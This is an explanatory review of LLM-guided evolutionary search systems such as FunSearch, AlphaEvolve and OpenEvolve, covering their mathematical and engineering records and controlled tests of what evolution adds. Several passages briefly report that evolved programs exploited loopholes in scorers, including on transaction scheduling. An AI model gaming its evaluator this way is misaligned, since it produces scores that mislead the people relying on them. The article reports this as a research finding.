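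Sutskever considers it a more fundamental weakness that models generalise far worse than people do. He compares two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble an extreme version of the first. A better search does not obviously fix this, because an evolutionary loop can find an excellent answer to one problem after thousands of attempts and still leave the model no better at the next one.

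## Systems that have beaten human records

In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch improved on the best human answer to the cap set problem. The card game SET contains a small version of the problem. Each of its 81 cards has four features with three possible values, and three cards form a "set" if, on every feature, they are all alike or all different. The largest collection of cards with no set in it has 20 cards. Mathematicians call such a collection a cap set, and the general problem is to find the largest one when each card has n features and there are 3ⁿ cards. For n = 8, the largest cap set anyone had found had 496 elements, and FunSearch found one with 512, according to a talk by a member of the collaboration (Fawzi, 2026, *FunSearch*).

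The result is easy to check. Any two cards determine the one card that would complete a set, so a computer only has to confirm, for each of the 130,816 pairs in the collection, that the completing card is not in the collection.

Finding such a collection is much harder, because the 6,561 cards form about seven million sets. FunSearch's designers wrote a short program that goes through the cards in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a set. The language model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities. The program produces a valid cap set whatever the priorities are, so the evaluator only has to count the cards. Fawzi calls the designers' choice of this program skeleton crucial.

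For large n, the size of the largest cap set grows roughly like cⁿ, where c is an unknown number. FunSearch also raised the lower bound on c from 2.217 to 2.220, which closed roughly half a percent of the gap to the upper bound of about 2.75. This took a separate search, because combining copies of the 512-element set only gives a lower bound of 512^(1/8), or about 2.18.

The system's other well-known result was in online bin packing, where a program must assign each item to a bin as it arrives, using as few bins as possible. FunSearch evolved rules that used fewer bins than standard rules of thumb, such as choosing the fullest bin with enough room. That is a useful improvement, but rules of thumb are a weaker benchmark than the best known answer to an open problem.

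FunSearch needed millions of samples from its model and could evolve only 10 to 20 lines of code. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, needs thousands of samples and can evolve hundreds of lines, according to a comparison reproduced in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025). In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who is sceptical of much else about AlphaEvolve, called the drop in samples remarkable and unexpected.

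### AlphaEvolve and matrix multiplication

AlphaEvolve's most famous result, announced in May 2025, is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, by multiplying sums and differences of entries. His method also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, one more than AlphaEvolve's method.

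A method of this kind with r multiplications is an identity

AB = L₁(A)R₁(B)P₁ + … + Lᵣ(A)Rᵣ(B)Pᵣ,

where each Lₛ(A) is a weighted sum of A's entries, each Rₛ(B) is a weighted sum of B's entries, and each Pₛ is a fixed matrix. For 4 × 4 matrices and r = 48, that means finding 2,304 coefficients that satisfy 4,096 equations.

AlphaEvolve evolved a program to search for the coefficients. Novikov and colleagues gave it a starting program that used a standard gradient-based method, which repeatedly adjusts the coefficients to reduce the error. The evaluator ran each evolved version from several random starting points. It scored each version on the lowest number of multiplications it reached and the fraction of starts that reached that number, so a version could score higher by becoming more reliable, even if it set no new record. Over 15 mutations, the model added random noise, changed the optimiser,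 and added a penalty that pushed coefficients towards whole and half numbers. The evaluator also rounded the coefficients to such numbers, so the final identity is exact and anyone can verify it by expanding it.

Saving one multiplication in 49 matters mainly because the method can be applied repeatedly. On a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, six levels of the method would use about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. This comparison ignores additions, which also take time. Davis notes that theorists already know far faster methods for enormous matrices, but they are completely impractical.

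Davis also objected that AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so the method might need between 50 and 144 real multiplications for ordinary real matrices. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) soon resolved this objection in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. They used the fact that (U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW) = U⁻¹(AB)W for any invertible matrices U, V and W. Changing A and B this way turns one 48-multiplication method into another with different coefficients. They found a choice of U, V and W that removes the complex numbers and leaves only rational coefficients.

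*Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) recovered the same result using a general test for when such a conversion is possible. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) later gave a variant with smaller rounding errors. All this work is also an independent check of AlphaEvolve's original result.

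Igor Kaporin seems to have reached 48 multiplications six months before AlphaEvolve, using nonlinear least squares, a conventional numerical technique. Google DeepMind (2025) presented AlphaEvolve's result as an improvement on the best method known since 1969, but Dumas and colleagues point out in a footnote that Kaporin had announced a similar result in November 2024. AlphaEvolve's method proved more useful, because Moran and colleagues proved that a change like the one above cannot convert Kaporin's method into one for real numbers. The University of Lille's catalogue of matrix-multiplication methods credits AlphaEvolve with the original version of the method it lists, and Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* credits it with the first such method over the complex numbers. Epoch AI gives 48 as the current best and poses 47 as an open problem.

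AlphaEvolve reduced the lowest known number of multiplications for 14 matrix sizes. For a 3 × 4 matrix times a 4 × 7 matrix, for example, the number fell from 66 to 63. One of the 14 results follows directly from another. A 4 × 8 matrix is two 4 × 4 matrices side by side, so lowering the count for two 4 × 4 matrices from 49 to 48 also lowers the count for a 4 × 4 matrix times a 4 × 8 matrix from 98 to 96. For some sizes, the researchers got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program. Other search methods have kept making progress too. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication*, from October 2025, reports improved counts for about thirty sizes using a search that moves between known methods by fixed algebraic steps.

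### More than 50 mathematical problems

Novikov and colleagues also applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 problems in analysis, geometry, combinatorics and number theory. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them, beat it on about 20%, and fell short on about 5%. Some of the matched constructions were probably already optimal.

The size of the improvements varied a lot. The side length of the smallest regular hexagon known to hold 12 unit hexagons fell from 4 to 3.942. In a problem of Paul Erdős about how much two sets of numbers must overlap, the upper bound fell only from 0.380926 to 0.380924. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, one more than the previous record. Davis calculates that the extra sphere closes 0.36% of the gap between the old record and the best proven upper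 limit, 868.

In most of these problems, the evolved program was a search method with a fixed time limit, such as 1,000 seconds. It received the best construction so far and tried to improve it. Early programs made large gains from crude starting points, and later ones specialised in fine adjustments. One slow call to the language model could lead to millions of quick trials by ordinary code, so a few thousand model samples may involve billions of constructions. This makes it difficult to compare the search with human effort by counting candidates.

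Researchers outside Google have come close to many of these records with open systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source system of the same type matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Setting such records therefore doesn't require Google's code.

### Tao and colleagues on 67 problems

Davis complained that Google had published only the problems where AlphaEvolve set a record. Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, partly addressed this in November 2025. They tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some already solved, and set out to report every attempt, including brief ones and failures. It rediscovered the best known answer in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short of it in some.

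Setting up a problem usually took a few hours. On one problem in analysis, the cheapest way to beat the published upper bound of 1.50992 on an unknown constant was to run a weak model many times, for a few dollars in total model fees. Mathematicians had once conjectured that the bound could not go below π/2, or about 1.571, but earlier numerical searches had already disproved this.

One of the best results concerns Kakeya sets. Take a three-dimensional grid with p points along each side, where p is prime and lines wrap around at the edges. A Kakeya set contains a full line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that worked for many primes at once, because a list of points for one prime would not have suggested a theorem. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, it found sets of size at most

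p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8.

For p = 5, this is 53 of the 125 points. Earlier work had established the first two terms, so the improvement is only in what follows them.

Deep Think, a Google model for long mathematical reasoning, then proved the formula correct. AlphaProof, another Google system, turned the proof into one that a computer could check line by line. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. The four-dimensional construction was also quite close to one in an existing paper, which they had not given to AlphaEvolve.

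A small hint improved AlphaEvolve's results on a related problem, finding small Nikodym sets. For every point in a q × q grid, a Nikodym set must contain all the other points on some line through that point. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. The researchers then ran it again and told it that sets leaving out about q^(3/2) points were possible, which mathematicians already knew for the grids in question. It immediately found sets that left out a constant fraction of q^(3/2) points and eventually matched the known result. The hint gave it a better target but no new technique, and on an open problem nobody can be sure what target to give.

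In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve generated a Nikodym set made from complicated surfaces that Deep Think could not easily analyse. The mathematicians simplified the set by hand and added ideas from probability, which gave them a better set than both AlphaEvolve's and the previous record.

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when a specialist in the problem was using it. Insightful advice in the prompt almost always led to much better results. They say it excels at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new idea, and that experts with traditional methods could have matched some of its improvements.

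*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide the system to valid solutions. That is hard to reconcile with a few hours per problem, unless those hours cover only the initial set-up and not the later revisions. Novikov and colleagues also had help from Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano, who suggested most of the open problems behind the team's new results and advised on how to formulate them.

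### Nine Ramsey numbers

In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (March 2026), Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta used AlphaEvolve to improve lower bounds on Ramsey numbers, which many people had already worked on. The Ramsey number R(r, s) is the smallest number of guests at a party that guarantees either r people who all know each other or s people who are all strangers. For example, R(3, 3) = 6. Mathematicians can prove that R(3, 13) is at least 61 by finding one pattern of acquaintance among 60 people that has no three mutual acquaintances and no 13 mutual strangers. They represent such a pattern as a graph, with a point for each person and a line between people who know each other.

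| Ramsey number | Previous lower bound | New lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| R(3, 13) | 60 | 61 |
| R(3, 18) | 99 | 100 |
| R(4, 13) | 138 | 139 |
| R(4, 14) | 147 | 148 |
| R(4, 15) | 158 | 159 |
| R(4, 16) | 170 | 174 |
| R(4, 18) | 205 | 209 |
| R(4, 19) | 213 | 219 |
| R(4, 20) | 234 | 237 |

Each evolved program returned two graphs. If the first was valid and had v points, it scored v, or 2v if it tied the record, or 4v if it beat the record. For R(3, 13), where the record was 59 points, valid graphs with 58, 59 and 60 points scored 58, 118 and 240. The second graph could be larger and did not have to be valid. It earned a bonus of up to half a point, depending on how few violations it had compared with a random graph of the same size. Without this bonus, a program that nearly found a valid 60-point graph would have scored the same as one that came nowhere close, so selection could not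 have favored the closer one.

The winning program for R(3, 13) starts by placing the points in a circle and joining every pair whose distance around the circle is in a chosen list. It finds the largest valid graph of this type, then adds one point at a time. It connects each new point to at least one member of every existing group of 12 points that have no connections between them, so that no such group can grow to 13. It briefly tries several sets of connections and refines the most promising one, increasing the penalty for whichever type of violation is more common. People had used many of these techniques before, but AlphaEvolve's programs typically chained several together.

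Each evolved program seems to work only for the case it evolved for, even when it runs for a fairly long time on another. So the general method here is AlphaEvolve plus the scoring rule that the researchers designed. For R(3, 3) and R(3, 4), the model reproduced the known graphs from memory.

Nagda and colleagues published the nine graphs, so anyone can check them. Their results table covers 35 Ramsey numbers, including the nine records, and AlphaEvolve matched or beat the previous best on each. The table omits R(5, 5), probably the most famous unsolved case, and several others, such as R(3, 12) and R(4, 8). It doesn't show whether AlphaEvolve fell short on these or was never tried on them.

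The same three researchers had earlier used AlphaEvolve on a harder type of question, which was how closely any fast algorithm can approximate the best solution to problems such as the travelling salesman problem. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025) describes how the system evolved code that generated small finite structures, and how those structures led to stronger theorems. People had to do a lot of work to design proofs with a gap that such a structure could fill.

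### Data centres and other engineering

AlphaEvolve's best-known engineering result is a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while some of its processors are still idle, and the idle processors are then stranded, because no new job can use them. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take up, and m the fraction of its free memory. The evolved rule gives the machine a score of

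−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job would take half of each resource on one machine, and half the free processors but only an eighth of the free memory on another. The first machine scores −3 and the second −4.875. The rule therefore picks the first, which uses both resources evenly and avoids leaving the second with plenty of memory but few processors.

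The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Google tested the winning rule on recent workloads it had not used in the search, then deployed it across all its data centres. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's total computing resources compared with the rule Google was already using, which was also the starting point for the search. Google made the measurement itself, and Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* repeats the figure without an independent check. Still, a gain measured in daily operation is stronger evidence than a simulated one.

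AlphaEvolve also sped up a common operation in running language models by 32% and shortened the training of Google's Gemini model. It found unnecessary bits in a chip circuit that engineers had already heavily optimised, but standard design software caught the same simplification later in the process.

Computer systems offer many problems like these, because engineers can run a program and measure its speed or cost. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) argues that AI is upending research on such systems. It predicts that AI will take over finding and optimising algorithms, while people choose the problems, propose starting points and interpret the results. Google's scheduling project already worked roughly this way. Engineers supplied the simulator, the starting rule and the definition of success.

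In May 2026, Google DeepMind published an impact report on AlphaEvolve's first year. All the figures in it are self-reported. The AlphaEvolve team lists, among others:

- 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants, after changes to a model that corrects DNA sequencing data
- an increase from 14% to over 88% in how often a neural network finds a workable solution to a power-grid problem
- quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier, conventionally optimised ones
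- a 20% cut in the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage
- delivery routes 10.4% more efficient than the logistics company FM Logistic's previous solution, saving more than 15,000 kilometres a year

The report gives no compute budgets and no count of the projects that failed. Most of the comparisons are with an organisation's previous solution, which may not have been close to the best that experts could do. The figures show that people use the system far beyond pure mathematics, but they are weak evidence of superhuman ability in any of these fields.

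### Which problems suit the method

Fawzi lists three features that made the cap set problem suitable for FunSearch. Candidates were quick to evaluate, and the score indicated how good each one was. The problem was difficult for other search methods. And a short program could describe a good solution, because the problem has a lot of structure.

The later successes mostly share the first feature, and researchers often had to create it. One of the 67 problems asked for an arrangement of cylinders in which every pair touches. Counting the touching pairs would score a near miss the same as a wide gap, so Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances between the cylinders instead, and the search became faster and more successful. They also warn that the search sometimes exploited loopholes in a score. For Ramsey numbers, the method can only raise lower bounds. An upper bound requires a proof that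 no suitable graph of a certain size exists, which no single example can establish.

A valid graph with 60 points beats the best previous human result on R(3, 13), so in that sense narrow superhuman results exist, even though the problems were selected. But a success rate on selected problems is weak evidence of the rate on problems in general. Mathematicians chose the problems behind AlphaEvolve's 20% success rate because the system could attempt them, and even the more complete list of 67 consists mostly of questions about upper and lower bounds.

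Missing information makes the rate harder to interpret. When Davis wrote in June 2025, Google had published only the statements of the 13 problems where AlphaEvolve set a record, omitting the others to avoid clutter. He wanted to know, for example, whether it had tried the sphere problem only in 11 dimensions, where the gap between the bounds is especially large. He also asked how much human time and computing each result had taken, and how many attempts with different settings. The number of attempts matters because a record set on the first would mean something quite different from one set on the hundredth.

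Some of the records were also easier to beat than they sound. The previous 11-dimensional record of 592 spheres was recent, and one of the two papers that reached it covers this case in a single paragraph out of 26 pages. The old bound for R(4, 18) came from comparing it with other Ramsey numbers rather than from a search for that case, and AlphaEvolve improved it by four. AlphaEvolve improved the bounds for R(4, 13) and R(4, 14), where specialists had run dedicated searches in 2015, by only one each. Matrix multiplication is the clearest example of a problem that many people had tried hard to improve, but Kaporin seems to have reached the same number before AlphaEvolve.

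Novikov and colleagues tested versions of AlphaEvolve without the evolutionary loop, and those versions did worse on two problems. But other AI systems have since solved open problems using different methods. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 5.6 Pro models have resolved many of Erdős's problems, and that its Astra model produced ten results on longstanding questions, including a disproof of a conjecture by Alain Connes. Many of these questions call for a proof rather than a construction, so the results are not directly comparable to AlphaEvolve's. In 2026, Nagda and colleagues considered it unclear whether simply prompting a language model would find record-breaking graphs like theirs.

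## Controlled tests of what evolution adds

Researchers isolate the contribution of evolutionary search by replacing it with something simpler and giving both versions the same model and budget.

The result depends heavily on what replaces evolution. In independent sampling, the plain form of best-of-N, no attempt benefits from an earlier one. Sequential best-of-N builds only on the best candidate so far, without an archive of alternatives, islands or crossover. If evolution beats independent sampling, then building on earlier attempts helps, but evolution has to beat sequential best-of-N to show that populations and diversity help.

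### Early tests in favour of evolution

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on the matrix-multiplication and touching-spheres problems, removing one component at a time. Without evolution, the model received the same starting program in every prompt, even after it had written better ones. This version did worse than the full system, as did versions that lacked other parts, including one without the detailed context in its prompts and one that used only a small model.

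This test is good evidence that AlphaEvolve gains from building on its own results. But the stripped-down version throws away all its progress, so the test can't show whether the archive and islands add anything over keeping the single best program.

Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025) used more demanding baselines in *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*. They evolved plain-English answers to planning problems, such as travel itineraries and meeting schedules, and used a program to check each plan against the constraints. At the same inference cost, evolution outperformed both best-of-N sampling and sequential revision, in which the model keeps rewriting its own draft. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, it solved more than 98% of the problems.

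Sequential revision does build on earlier attempts, so comparing evolution with it is more informative. But revision doesn't pick the best of several drafts before continuing. A rewrite can make a plan worse, and the next rewrite may then start from the worse version. Evolution's advantage could therefore come from selection alone, rather than from keeping a population.

### Thirty harnesses on equal budgets

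*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) started with sequential best-of-N as a baseline and rebuilt more complex systems from it by adding one component at a time. It compared 30 harnesses on 12 model-problem pairs, using more than 3.1 million rollouts. The four models were open and had 3, 4, 20 and 120 billion parameters.

One of the three problems was packing 26 circles. Another, the Heilbronn problem, is to place points inside an equilateral triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The last, the second autocorrelation inequality, asks for a non-negative function f that maximises

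‖f∗f‖₂² / (‖f∗f‖₁ · ‖f∗f‖∞), where (f∗f)(x) = ∫ f(t) f(x − t) dt.

The numerator is the integral of the square of f∗f, and the denominator is the integral of f∗f times the maximum of f∗f. The ratio would be 1 if f∗f were constant wherever it is not zero, so the goal is to find an f that makes f∗f as flat as possible.

In each round, the baseline prompts the model for several edits of the best program so far. The two smallest models each produced 16 edits a round for 100 rounds, or 1,600 rollouts. The 20-billion-parameter model got 320 rollouts and the largest got 160, to limit the cost. For each model, every other harness got the same number of rollouts as the baseline, however it divided them up.

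Five changes turn the baseline into OpenEvolve:

1. The harness draws the parent from the K best programs instead of always using the best one.
2. With probability ε, it draws the parent from all earlier programs, good or bad.
3. It asks for fewer edits per parent and runs more rounds.
4. It adds other programs to the prompt as inspirations, chosen from a MAP-Elites grid.
5. It splits the search into islands.

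Gupta and colleagues also rebuilt the search from another system, TTT-Discover, but left out the training that TTT-Discover normally gives its model during a run. The search rates each program by the best score among its descendants and adds a bonus for programs it has rarely tried.

Repeated runs matter because luck has a large effect on scores. On the autocorrelation problem, 30 runs with the same model, harness and starting code split into a low-scoring group and a high-scoring group. The split depended mostly on how large the evolved program's adjustments to its function were. Someone comparing two harnesses on one run each could easily have picked the wrong one.

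They therefore ran the baseline 100 times on each problem with the smaller models and 30 times with the larger ones, and ran every other harness five times. To test a harness on one pairing, they compared the best of its five scores with the best of five randomly drawn baseline runs, repeating the draw 100,000 times. The p-value is the share of draws in which the baseline did at least as well as the harness.

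This test exaggerates some wins. A random draw can never exceed the best run in the pool, so any harness that beats that run even slightly gets a p-value of about 1 in 100,000. Yet if a harness were no different from the baseline, one of its five runs would be the best of all 35 about one time in seven. Many of the apparent wins with the larger models on the Heilbronn problem have p-values of this type.

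### No harness reliably beat the baseline

To judge a harness overall, Gupta and colleagues counted how often it beat a random draw of baseline results on at least seven of the 12 pairings. They then shuffled the harness's runs with the baseline's to see how often chance alone would produce as high a count. With 30 harnesses, one is likely to look good by luck, so they also applied a standard correction for testing many harnesses.

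The most successful harness was barely more complicated than the baseline. It edited the best program so far four times out of five, and a randomly chosen earlier one the rest of the time. It won a majority of pairings in 91% of draws, with a p-value of 0.023, but the correction raised that to 0.678, so luck could easily explain the result.

The full OpenEvolve recipe came last, winning a majority in only 3% of draws. A harness identical to the baseline would win one in about 39%, because a six–six split does not count as a win. This test does not prove that OpenEvolve is worse either, because about 2% of the shuffled harnesses scored even lower, and a result at that level would not be statistically significant after the same correction.

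The results on individual pairings are stronger evidence. On seven of the 12, at least 95% of baseline draws matched or beat OpenEvolve with one island. The same was true on seven pairings for the version with several islands. Fewer than one such result in 12 would be expected by chance. OpenEvolve's extra machinery usually made results worse on these problems and budgets.

Evolution helped in a few places. On the Heilbronn problem with the 4-billion-parameter model, OpenEvolve averaged 0.589 with one island, against 0.321 for the baseline, but its average fell to 0.116 with four islands. With the 20-billion-parameter model on the same problem, OpenEvolve did worse than the baseline with one island and better with three. Tuning the number of islands on one model would therefore have misled a designer about the other.

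One harness in the same data tested selection by always using a random earlier program as the parent, so the model still edited existing code but high scorers got no preference. Its average score was below the baseline's on 11 of the 12 pairings, sometimes by a lot. On the Heilbronn problem with the 4-billion-parameter model, it averaged 0.111, compared with 0.321 for the baseline. Preferring better programs clearly helps, although more elaborate ways of preferring them brought no reliable gain.

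No harness in the study did well enough on enough pairings to stand out. Five runs per harness would miss a modest advantage, though, so this result does not show that the harnesses are equally good.

If no harness is best on every problem, one option is to start several and drop the ones that fall behind. Gupta and colleagues simulated this with their logged runs. In the best version, 12 runs start, five continue past a quarter of the budget for a full run, two continue past half, and one continues past three-quarters. Together they use the same budget as five full runs. The average score was 85.75%, against 84.35% for five runs of the baseline and 82.49% for five runs of a harness picked at random. Nearly nine-tenths of the gain over the baseline came from the Heilbronn problem.

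Gideoni, Risi and Gal had reached a similar conclusion in February 2026, in *Simple baselines are competitive with code evolution*. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary, simple methods matched sophisticated code-evolution pipelines, and performance depended mainly on the prompt and on how people had set up the space of possible programs. This fits mathematicians' finding that expert hints greatly improved AlphaEvolve's results.

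A better-designed harness can still help. According to the same summary, Tanveer's *Levi* (2026) used a redesigned search that needed far fewer samples than OpenEvolve and could make up for a smaller model. OpenEvolve's poor results are therefore weak evidence against AlphaEvolve, which it only imitates.

### Rankings that change with the budget

A user can use a fixed number of rollouts on one long search or on many short ones. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, measured how much this choice matters. They tested OpenEvolve and two newer systems, EvoX and AdaEvolve, all with the same inexpensive model, gpt-5-mini. EvoX evolves its own rule for choosing parents, and AdaEvolve adjusts its search as it goes.

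The five tasks were circle packing, the Heilbronn problem and three problems from computer systems. PRISM involves scheduling work on servers that run language models, Cloudcast involves sending data to many places at the lowest transfer cost, and the third involves scheduling database transactions. Each system tested ran 40 independent searches, called seeds, of 200 iterations on every task. The logs made it possible to calculate the expected best score for any number of seeds and iterations up to those limits.

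The best split of the budget between seeds and iterations varied widely. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, EvoX did best with four seeds run for 196 iterations each, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 seeds run for 22 iterations each. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve gained nothing more from runs longer than 40 iterations.

The ranking of the systems also changed with the number of seeds. EvoX came last on Cloudcast when each system had one seed and first when each had 40. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve led with one seed and EvoX with 40. Researchers usually compare such systems on one to three runs, so many published rankings could easily reverse with a larger budget.

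The 40-seed rankings are also uncertain, because each system's score comes from only the best of its 40 runs, and another 40 runs might produce a different winner. On transaction scheduling, the ranking is partly due to programs that exploited a gap in the scorer.

Running more seeds improved results in nearly every case. In circle packing, EvoX's expected score rose from 2.614 with one seed to 2.636 with 40, about equal to the best published results. Restarting the search from scratch is therefore a strong alternative to using islands that exchange programs.

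### Paying by the token

Counting rollouts understates the compute that evolution uses relative to independent sampling, because an evolutionary prompt contains the parent program and part of the archive, while an independent sample's prompt contains only the task description. In a later paper, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) returned to their 600 logged runs and found that one evolutionary candidate used about 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, depending on the system and task. An independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. A comparison with equal numbers of candidates therefore gives evolution nearly six times the compute of independent sampling.

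They drew 8,000 independent samples for each task and compared the two methods at equal token counts, after removing programs that had exploited the scorers. They later repeated parts of the comparison with two other models. The table shows evolution's best score divided by the best score from independent sampling, with the range across the three evolutionary systems.

| Task | gpt-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
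|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | not tested |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | not tested |
| Cloudcast | 0.99–1.05 | not tested | 1.53–1.59 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02–1.04 | not tested | 1.15–1.25 |
| PRISM | 1.00 | not tested | 1.06–1.15 |

With gpt-5-mini, evolution's lead was 5% or less on 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task. Oved and colleagues conclude that these systems' lead is often an accounting artifact, but accounting plays a smaller role in their own results. Once they had removed the exploits, evolution was already within 5% on 11 of the 15 combinations at equal numbers of candidates. Comparing at equal numbers of tokens instead cut the average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07.

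A small percentage lead can also matter a lot. In circle packing, none of the evolutionary runs scored above about 2.636, so a 4% lead puts independent sampling at roughly 2.54 at best, no better than a simple five-by-five grid with one extra circle. That 4% separates a simple construction from a record, on a problem where AlphaEvolve's improvement was less than 0.1%. More samples would not have closed the gap, since the last doubling of the sample size added nothing.

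We can also learn little from the ties on PRISM, but for a different reason. Nearly every system in these studies finishes with a score of about 26.26 there, so the benchmark can barely distinguish better methods from worse ones.

Oved and colleagues let evolution use whichever number of seeds worked best in hindsight, which favours evolution. But the pool of samples limited the comparison to about a fifth of the logged evolutionary search. At that point evolution was still improving and sampling had mostly levelled off, so they describe evolution's margins as lower bounds.

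With Haiku, results split between the two mathematical problems in much the same way, but with Gemini, evolution led independent sampling by at least 6% on every combination and by more than 50% on Cloudcast. Evolution's lead therefore depends on the model as well as the task. The paper's summary for gpt-5-mini, that the lead "largely vanishes", is wrong for Gemini.

### Letting an agent direct the search

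In all these systems, people decide in advance how the harness will choose parents, or at least how it may adapt its choices. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) leaves that decision to the model. A coding agent, a language model with tools for writing and running code, chooses which earlier attempts to look at, runs its own experiments, and decides when to submit a candidate. A separate server scores the candidate and stores it in a database with its ancestry and the ideas behind it. The agent can imitate MAP-Elites, but does not have to, with a single database query that returns the best candidate for each idea.

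The agent starts a new session when it stalls or when its context, the text it must reread at every step, grows too long. The new session can query the database but does not contain the earlier reasoning. After more than five candidates without an improvement, restarting raised both the chance of an improvement and its average size.

In the clearest comparison, systems tried to make a program run in as few cycles as possible on a simulated processor, a task from Anthropic. All the systems used Claude Opus 5 and spent the same amount of money. AgentDiscover reached 1,016 cycles for $25 and 960 for $100. EvoX, the best of the fixed or adaptive evolutionary systems, reached 1,098 by $100 and did not improve with the remaining $18.

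Farahbakhsh and colleagues also ran tests on five past contests from AtCoder, a competitive-programming site, where entrants write programs for hard optimisation problems. At equal spending, AgentDiscover's programs would have placed first among the original competitors in all five contests, while OpenEvolve's would have placed 1st, 5th, 15th, 37th and 10th. Another agent-led system, CORAL, beat AgentDiscover in one contest and would have won three. When the standings include programs submitted after the contests, AgentDiscover ranks between first and fifth.

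On 11 further tasks, AgentDiscover led on seven and tied for first on four. Each system could submit up to 100 candidates, but this limit matches their budgets poorly because AgentDiscover's agent can test many ideas privately before submitting one. Every entry in these tables comes from a single run, and Oved and colleagues had shown how easily single runs can mislead. The gap on the processor task is large enough to take seriously, unlike the difference between 618.0 and 618.4 on Cloudcast.

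These results suggest that a strong model can outperform the selection rules people have designed, but they don't show that it can do without evolution, because the agent still varies earlier candidates, sees their scores and builds on some of them. Farahbakhsh and colleagues have not analysed which search strategies it follows. AgentDiscover differs from the older systems both in letting its agent direct the search and in letting it run its own experiments, and either difference could account for the gain. There was also no sequential best-of-N baseline, so it's unclear how much of the lead over OpenEvolve a simpler loop with the same model would have achieved.

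### Selection or diversity?

Most of the tests with negative results used small or inexpensive models, so their findings may not apply to AlphaEvolve. But tests with stronger models also provide little support for the standard evolutionary harness. In AgentDiscover's tests, the harness did worse than an agent using the same model.

In *AutoAssumption*, Sadalski, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller test, using Claude Fable 5.1 to improve a method for deciding which parts of a language model's working memory to discard. OpenEvolve scored 0.4 points more than their own system, which changes one assumption of an algorithm at a time, and 1.2 points more than AIDE, another code-search system. Across three repeats, the standard deviation was 1.39 points for OpenEvolve and 4.09 for AIDE, so the differences could easily be luck. Each search also tested only ten candidates, which is hardly enough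 for a population to matter.

The narrow choice of problems is a more serious weakness. Four of these five studies use circle packing, and three use the Heilbronn problem. A test on PRISM alone would suggest that the method makes no difference, while repeatedly improving a good program helps on the Heilbronn problem. Researchers have also published so many solutions to circle packing that a recent model may know good approaches from its training data, which would help a single sample more than a long search.

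The other main reply is that a tie with sequential best-of-N doesn't count against evolution, because sequential best-of-N is itself a simple evolutionary search. Specialists have long studied it as a (1 + λ) evolution strategy, with one parent and λ offspring. If "evolution" means this loop, there is good evidence that it helps. AlphaEvolve did worse without it, choosing parents at random lowered most scores in the 30-harness study, and independent sampling fell far short of record scores in circle packing.

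The evidence that populations help is much weaker. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, keeping the 10 to 30 best programs as possible parents rarely helped, and adding islands and inspirations usually hurt. According to Oved and colleagues, *Hill sampling for test-time scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) argues that researchers can drop archives and just sample edits to the best verified solution. Oved and colleagues note that the comparison measures compute in hours rather than tokens. In AgentDiscover, four agents sharing a database found good solutions sooner than one, but did not save money.

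Diversity may still be useful, because a greedy search needs a way out of dead ends. In these tests, the researchers usually provided one by running the search several times and keeping the best result. Five separate runs of sequential best-of-N already explore five lines of descent. An archive or a set of islands has to do better than those restarts, and it is at a disadvantage if it divides a small budget, since four islands that share 160 rollouts have only 40 each.

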